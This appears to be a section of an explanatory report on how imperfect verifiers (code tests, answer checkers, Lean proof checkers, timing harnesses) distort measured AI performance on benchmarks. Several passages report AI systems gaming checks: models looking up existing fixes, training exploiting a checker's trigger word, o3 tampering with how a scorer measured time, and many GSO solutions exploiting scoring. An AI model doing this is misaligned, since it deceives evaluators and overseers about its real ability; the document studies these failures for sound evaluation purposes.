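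Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests to accept programs and the longer test sets to decide whether they were correct. Programs from weaker models that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the longer ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Using the original tests for both steps would have hidden the difference.

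Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models truly understand less of the tasks. The odds formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. A weaker model has fewer correct programs among its samples, so a larger share of its accepted programs will be wrong even if the tests catch the same share of its mistakes. The effect also came largely from tasks with poor tests, and better tests for those tasks would raise the ceiling.

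When tasks differ in difficulty, later acceptances are less trustworthy than earlier ones. Suppose a system is right 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never right on the other half. Its average accuracy per attempt is still 20%, and the checker has the same error rates as before.

| Attempts allowed | Success rate the checker reports | A correct answer exists | System delivers a correct answer | System delivers a wrong answer |
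|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 43.0% | 14.7% |
| 20 | 82.1% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 53.4% |

After 20 attempts the system has solved nearly all the tasks it can, and most of the checker's further acceptances are wrong answers to the impossible half of the tasks. An evaluator who relied on the checker would think the best of 20 attempts beats a single attempt by 59 points, when the true figure is 30.

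If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is five attempts. Stroebl and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with real programs, counting the harm from a wrong program as up to eight times the benefit of a correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they applied no penalty for extra attempts. For some weak models it was zero, meaning the user would do better without the system. The wrong programs that passed the tests were also less readable than the correct ones, with worse naming and commenting.

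### Why a few attempts don't predict many

Some verifiers give a score, such as the share of tests passed, and the evaluator chooses the minimum score for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for any one question, the accuracy of repeated sampling depends only on this curve and on the share of samples that are correct. The average number of samples the system must draw is

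1 ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

so a stricter threshold means more samples. With few samples, performance depends on the lenient end of the curve. With many, it depends on the strict end, where the important quantity is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get a top score. One end says little about the other.

Suppose 20% of samples are correct, and two scoring programs each accept 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones at a lenient threshold. With either program, 37% of accepted answers are correct, and the system draws about two samples per question on average before one is accepted. The evaluator then raises both thresholds until each program accepts about 11% of samples, so the system needs about nine samples per question. One program now accepts half of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, so 93% of its accepted answers are correct. The other program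 also gives top scores to many wrong answers, so it accepts 20% of the correct answers and 8.5% of the wrong ones, and still only 37% of its accepted answers are correct.

Dorner and colleagues proved that knowing accuracy exactly up to some number of samples may not rule out a later rise to 100% or fall to zero. If the curve has the usual bowed shape, accuracy can't fall, but it may stop improving at once or rise to 100%. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models as verifiers on school and competition mathematics supported the theory. A developer who tests a checker with four samples per question therefore can't extrapolate the result to a thousand. Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples instead of the first to pass a threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because both methods approach the same limit.

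### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A mathematics checker usually compares only the final answer, so it accepts a correct answer even if the working is wrong or missing. One model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its answer of 3 was still correct. In another case, Llama 3.1 70B described a plan for solving a competition problem, did none of the calculations and stated the correct answer.

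Both examples come from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They had people read the solutions step by step. The readers counted missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts as errors, and ignored slips that didn't matter. The gap between the automatic and human scores persisted as the number of samples grew. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of the accepted ones on harder problems, as the odds formula predicts.

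The gap was especially large for the share of problems with at least one accepted solution among all the samples, which evaluators often treat as the best a model could do. This share was far above what a reward model achieved by choosing one solution when the scoring was automatic, but the difference was smaller when people checked the reasoning. So the automatic score overstated how far the reward model fell short of the best available solution.

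Whether these are errors depends on what the user wants. Bad reasoning matters to a student or a mathematician, but not to someone who needs only the number. Wang and colleagues tested older models that didn't produce long reasoning before answering, so such flaws may be more or less common now.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The AI system sees only the code and a description of the problem, and most of the hidden tests come from the original human fix. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after experts had removed many faulty tasks from an earlier version. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

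In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a much higher figure. The company had selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
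| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another, the original human repair fixed three problems and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one of them.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. GPT-5.4 nano's best-of-eight score of 79.0%, given at the start, is 21 points short of perfect, and faulty tests in these 82 tasks could account for up to 16 of those points.

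Models can still pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned the unstated parameter that the tests required and the software version that introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A single score can't separate the effect of memorised solutions, which make the shortfall look smaller, from that of overly strict tests, which make it look larger.

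### How a benchmark with broken tasks can yield a score of 80%

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%.

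The faults included overly strict tests, tests that checked too little, and incomplete or misleading descriptions. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers'. The model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers did.

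One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The agents classed about 30 tasks as having tests that checked too little, and the engineers classed about 69 that way. A model that passed all of those would still have had to pass at least 26 or 36 other broken tasks. It could do so if its repair happened to match an unstated requirement, for instance by following the conventions of nearby code, or it might remember the original repair. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own results.

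Some models could look up the answer. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that some test setups gave agents access to the project's later history or its public website, and that agents found existing fixes there. CAIS blocked both routes in its own tests but warns that stronger models may find others.

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each explanation contributed because, as Ganhotra points out, the company did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, other developers could calculate separate scores for the sound and broken tasks. A high score on tasks with overly strict tests would suggest memory or copying. Developers could also detect a real shortfall, in the form of a low score on the sound tasks, that can't be seen in the overall score.

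### Accepted repairs that maintainers would refuse

These audits were mostly about correct repairs that tests reject. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, studied the opposite problem, faulty repairs that tests accept. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review 296 AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each repair. They could reject a repair if it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was badly written.

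METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI repairs that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

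The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 human repairs, the 68% could easily be 13 points too high or too low, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would make the AI ones look worse by comparison. Part of the 24-point gap exists because maintainers and tests apply different standards. The tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also care about style and whether they will be able to maintain it, so they can refuse a repair that the tests were right to pass.

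METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a repair after getting comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several newer generations have since replaced it.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a repair worth accepting on only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that 59% of its audited tasks had serious flaws, because OpenAI looked for faulty tasks among those that a strong model kept failing, while METR asked whether particular failed repairs were good enough to merge. A repair can be bad even if the test that rejected it was unfair. With only 27 tasks in the sample, the true share of tasks with an acceptable failed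 repair could also plausibly be as high as 19%.

### Which way each error moves the shortfall

The effect of an error depends on the reference point and on whether it affects a whole task or varies between outputs. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system solves each of 75 tasks on 80% of its attempts and never solves the other 25. Its average score on a single attempt is 60, and the best of eight attempts would score 75. The table shows what the evaluator would measure using the same tests for both scores.

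| Error in the tests | Usual score | Best of eight | Shortfall from 100 | Shortfall from the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| On 16% of tasks, they reject everything | 50.4 | 63 | 49.6 | 12.6 |
| On every task, they reject 10% of correct outputs | 54 | 75 | 46 | 21 |
| On 10% of tasks, they accept everything | 64 | 77.5 | 36 | 13.5 |
| On every task, they accept 10% of wrong outputs | 64 | 89.2 | 36 | 25.2 |

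False rejections make the shortfall from a perfect score too large, and false acceptances make it too small. A test that gives every output the same verdict makes the shortfall from the best of eight too small, whether the test is too strict or too lenient, because it hides all the differences between attempts. When the errors vary between outputs, as when a checker rejects an unusual way of writing the answer, the shortfall from the best of eight is too large in this example, because the best of eight has several chances to avoid a false rejection or benefit from a false acceptance, while a single attempt has only one.

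A test that requires a function name the task description doesn't mention is close to the second row, and an answer checker that rejects certain formats is closer to the third. The fifth row has the largest error in the last column. Measured by the tests in that row, choosing better among eight attempts appears able to gain 25 points, but perfect selection would gain 15.

If the system also uses the tests to choose which attempt to deliver, those tests will show no shortfall from its best attempt, as with any judge that scores its own top choice. The real shortfall can still be large, as it was in the example with 20 attempts.

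### Which errors do more harm in training

Developers also use verifiers to train models, by making accepted outputs more likely. Because training repeats this many times, it can expose gaps in the verifier that ordinary sampling would rarely reach.

Random mistakes do little damage in some experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small model on MBPP while reversing every verdict in randomly chosen batches, each containing answers to a single problem. With up to 20% of batches reversed, the final score was within about 1 point of the score from training with correct verdicts, although the error bars allow for a larger loss. Tolerance depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models could withstand up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but got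 worse on graph problems at 50%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this with J. If J is positive, correct outputs earn more reward than wrong ones on average, so random errors mainly slow learning down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. At the same J, false acceptances often did more harm than false rejections. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results at a J of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is modest, and Plesner and colleagues caution that their experiment with unequal error rates doesn't show which type is generally worse.

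False acceptances are much more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word. The model earns a reward every time it writes the word, but only 60% of the time when it tries to solve the problem, so training favours the word. If the word worked only half the time, trying to solve the problem would still earn rewards more often. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked half the time.

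Systematic false rejections can also do harm, though usually less. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model scored 51.8 when trained with an ordinary answer checker and 54.5 when researchers corrected the checker's false rejections. If the answer key is wrong, the checker makes both errors, rejecting the correct answer and rewarding a particular wrong one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on labels confirmed to be wrong lowered accuracy, and that five newer training algorithms did no better than the standard one.

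If a checker accepts wrong answers but the model doesn't learn to exploit this, the model's ability may hardly change, but the measurement may still be distorted. In another study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, weak programming tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by 0.2. A developer who judged progress by the training reward would have underestimated the remaining shortfall by about 8 points.

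## Proof checkers and problems with a known or bounded optimum

A proof checker inspects every step of an argument, whereas a test suite tries a program on only a limited number of inputs. Many recent AI results in mathematics rely on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. An accepted proof therefore establishes the formal statement in every case it covers, even if the system submitted a million invalid proofs first.

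A proof checker doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line translation of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and nobody can prove it.

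A translation can also make a problem too easy. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a combinatorics problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The translation assumed that no number below N was a period, which is impossible because every sequence repeats after a shift of 0. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

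These mistakes, called misformalizations, distort the shortfall in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 statements, of which 8 are mistakenly false and 4 mistakenly trivial. A system that can prove half of the 88 sound statements scores 44 + 4 = 48%, so the errors nearly cancel. A system that can prove all 88 scores 92%, the same kind of false ceiling that wrong answer keys create.

### How often the formal statement is wrong

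For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand. They reviewed every translation, then had AI models search for mistakes and checked what the models found. This process found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. For example, one theorem set an upper limit proportional to log ℓ on a positive quantity without excluding ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

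With only 50 statements, the true error rate for such work could plausibly be between about 13% and 35%. It may be higher for harder material, because Browning and colleagues mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean. They corrected the errors before releasing the statements, and by October 2, 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them. Those proofs show that no error made these 40 statements false, although some could still be weaker than the original theorems.

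*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a larger collection, mainly of research problems, whose maintainers had fixed 291 misformalizations. In at least 83% of these, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation. By October, Browning and colleagues had counted 511 fixes in a collection of 3,604 statements. These counts don't give an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and nobody knows how many errors remain.

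Older benchmarks have similar faults. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 school and competition problems, so even a perfect prover could score at most 96.7%. Provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, according to *Formal Conjectures*, so those scores must come from corrected versions or from a part of the set with fewer faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify which version they used.

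To see how much such errors matter, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems from four benchmarks. Two small provers had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two, so their true shortfall on these problems was still large. On another benchmark, where the translations had been too weak, repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

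A false formal statement is easier to expose than a wrong answer key, because a system can prove the statement's negation and the kernel can check that proof. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run provers on both a statement and its negation, which mostly reveals misformalizations. *h1* (2026), a report on an AI prover, lists eight results from the collection, two of which the system proved only after someone had corrected the statement. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a warning that the formal statement may be weaker than the original problem.

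### What an accepted proof leaves open

An evaluator also has to check that the formal statement matches the result being claimed. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an evaluator who counted all 290 main theorems as computer-checked would be mistaken in about 13% of cases.

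Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the proof's existence was the best evidence that the definitions were right.

The written proof that accompanies a Lean proof is a separate output, and it can be wrong even when the theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the breakdown of solutions to the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. This mismatch means that the Lean proof can't be used to score the written one, but it doesn't undermine the theorem. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the collection's existing formal statement with only technical changes. Bastounis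 and colleagues also show that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, but this is a worst-case result, and an expert can often check a short statement by reading it.

Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a fault in how it handled certain definitions. The developers say they fixed the fault within an hour of receiving a report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A second, independently written checker didn't have the same bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar had also built a proof that exploited separate bugs in both. Using two checkers therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less reliably against a system that searches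 for proofs both will accept.

A proof checker's verdict is only yes or no, so it doesn't measure elegance, clarity or usefulness. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, has a Lean certificate. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, according to her messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) rewrites a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle so that people can follow it. Measuring how far a valid proof falls short of the clearest possible one requires a human or AI judge, and those judges make errors.

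### Measuring the gap to the optimum

Optimization problems allow finer distinctions, because a program can both check whether a solution is valid and calculate how good it is. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Computing the length of a given tour is easy, but finding the length of the shortest one is hard, since even 20 cities allow about 60 quadrillion tours.

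A lower bound is a length that no tour can beat. Every tour has two roads at each city, so one simple bound adds the two shortest roads at every city and halves the total, because each road has two ends. Exact solvers use stronger bounds and divide the problem into cases, such as tours that use a particular road and tours that don't. The solver discards a case if its lower bound is at least as long as the best tour found so far. Once no cases remain, that tour is optimal. If the solver stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still a lower bound for the whole problem.

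Suppose an AI system finds a tour of 1,050 km, and the best published tour is 1,035 km. A solver has proved a lower bound of 1,000 km. The true optimum, which nobody knows, is 1,020 km.

| Reference point | Length | Apparent shortfall of the 1,050 km tour |
|---|---|---|
| Best known tour | 1,035 km | 1.4% |
| True optimum | 1,020 km | 2.9% |
| Proved lower bound | 1,000 km | 5.0% |

The evaluator can certify that the shortfall is at most 5%. Of the 50 km between the tour and the bound, 30 km is real shortfall and 20 km is slack in the bound. Even an optimal tour would show a gap of 2% until someone proved a better bound. Comparing against the best known tour can understate the shortfall but never overstate it, because that tour can't be shorter than the optimum. Together, the two comparisons place the real shortfall between 1.4% and 5%. These limits hold for every problem, whereas the maximum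 and split estimates described earlier lie on either side of the truth only on average, and only if the judge is unbiased.

Choosing the shortest of many valid tours also introduces no upward bias, because the program calculates each length exactly. Length may still be the wrong thing to minimise, since a driver who cares about time in traffic may prefer a longer tour. Comparing tour lengths with a lower bound on distance can't detect this problem.

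*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) measured gaps from the known optimum on five standard routing problems with 51 to 76 cities. A language model trained to write out tours directly produced tours about 2.7% above the optimum on average, and matched the optimum on one problem. Three earlier systems, in which language models designed the search method, had average gaps of 9.4% to 12.3%. Exact solvers can find the best tour for problems this small very quickly, so the benchmark measures the language models' shortfall well but doesn't show a practical advantage.

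On harder problems, AI systems have started to beat the best known solutions used as the reference point. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) gave AI coding agents scheduling problems in which each job needs several machines in a fixed order. The agents found schedules better than the best published ones in three established families of problems, so their shortfall measured against the published schedules would be negative. New lower bounds in the same study proved eight published schedules optimal, so an evaluator can be sure that those eight, unlike the others, cannot be improved.

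Some benchmarks don't measure the gap. According to *HeuriGym* (2025), ALE-Bench, another set of optimization tasks, reports Elo ratings. These compare competitors with one another, so a system could lead the ranking and still be far from the optimum.

### Best known and best possible

The Fourier transform shows how long the best known method can fall short of the best possible one. The transform separates a signal into its frequencies, and is used in phones and medical scanners. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published by Cooley and Tukey in 1965, needs about n log n arithmetic steps for n samples. For six decades nobody found a method that improved on this by more than a constant factor. The FFT therefore had no shortfall when measured against the best known rate of growth.

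In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that beats the FFT's running time of n log n. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Ignoring constant factors, this would save about three steps in every ten trillion for a signal of a million samples. The algorithm proved that the FFT wasn't optimal, but barely changed how far the FFT appears to fall short of the best achievable at practical sizes.

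OpenAI established the optimum in November. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. OpenAI proved that, up to constant factors, any such circuit needs at least n × √(log n) steps, and that n × (log n)^(½ + ε) steps are enough for any ε above zero. The two bounds therefore differ only by an arbitrarily small power of log n. With a million samples, log n is roughly 20 and √(log n) roughly 4.5, so the FFT uses up to about 4.5 times as many steps as necessary, ignoring constants.

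The Lean proof covers both bounds, and Maier finds that its statements match the paper. A blogger who rebuilt the proof also tested a statement deliberately altered to have an exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the check correctly rejected it.

Even a proved optimum depends on the model of computation. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that computing the Fourier transform takes at least about n log n steps if no weight in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. The FFT has essentially no shortfall under that restriction, but falls short by a factor of about √(log n) without it. Neither model counts the time a computer spends moving data, which dominates in practice, so Maier expects engineers to keep using the FFT.

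Expert belief is a poor substitute for a proof, and it can err in either direction. Before October, the best method for multiplying n-digit numbers took about n log n steps. Harvey (2026) says in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that this was "widely believed to be optimal". OpenAI's algorithm beat it, so the earlier method fell short of the best achievable even though it was widely believed not to.

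Many experts overestimated how fast two n × n matrices can be multiplied. The number of steps grows as n raised to some power, and Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) recalls colleagues' extreme confidence that the lowest possible power was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4. To those experts, an algorithm that achieves 9/4 would have seemed to take ten times as many steps as necessary for matrices with 10,000 rows, even though its growth rate was already the best possible.

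### When the score is a measured time

Many developers want a program that runs fast on a real machine. They have to measure its running time because no formula gives it exactly, and the measurement varies with the machine's temperature and whatever else it is running. Picking the program with the fastest measured time therefore tends to overstate its speed, just as picking the highest noisy score overstates quality.

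Suppose 16 versions of a program all really take 100 milliseconds, and each measurement has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. The lowest of the 16 measurements will average about 96.5 milliseconds, a false improvement of 3.5%. Timing the winner again gives 100 milliseconds on average. Averaging 25 timings of each version reduces the false improvement to 0.7%. Repeated timing is far cheaper than collecting 25 human ratings, but it doesn't remove errors that recur in every measurement. If every test uses the same small input, for example, a program may look fast only because the data stay in the processor's fastest memory.

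A faulty measuring program is more dangerous, because an AI system may learn to exploit it. Gabor describes a June 2025 case in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to speed up a piece of code, and the model instead tampered with how the scoring program measured time. Gabor also reports that on GSO, a benchmark for speeding up software, more than half of o3's apparent solutions and all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's exploited the scoring in some way. Newer models have since replaced both.

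One faked time can distort the reference point as well as the score. Suppose seven correctly timed attempts take 50 milliseconds each, and an eighth makes the scoring program record 1 millisecond. Compared with the best of the eight, the other seven appear 50 times too slow. If the system delivers the eighth attempt, it appears to have no shortfall, even if that code is no faster than the rest.

Evaluators can guard against this by running the clock on a separate machine that the program can't alter. They can also check recorded times against a lower bound. If the task requires reading 8 gigabytes from memory, and the hardware can read at most 2,000 gigabytes per second, no program can finish in less than 4 milliseconds, so a recorded time of 1 millisecond must be wrong.
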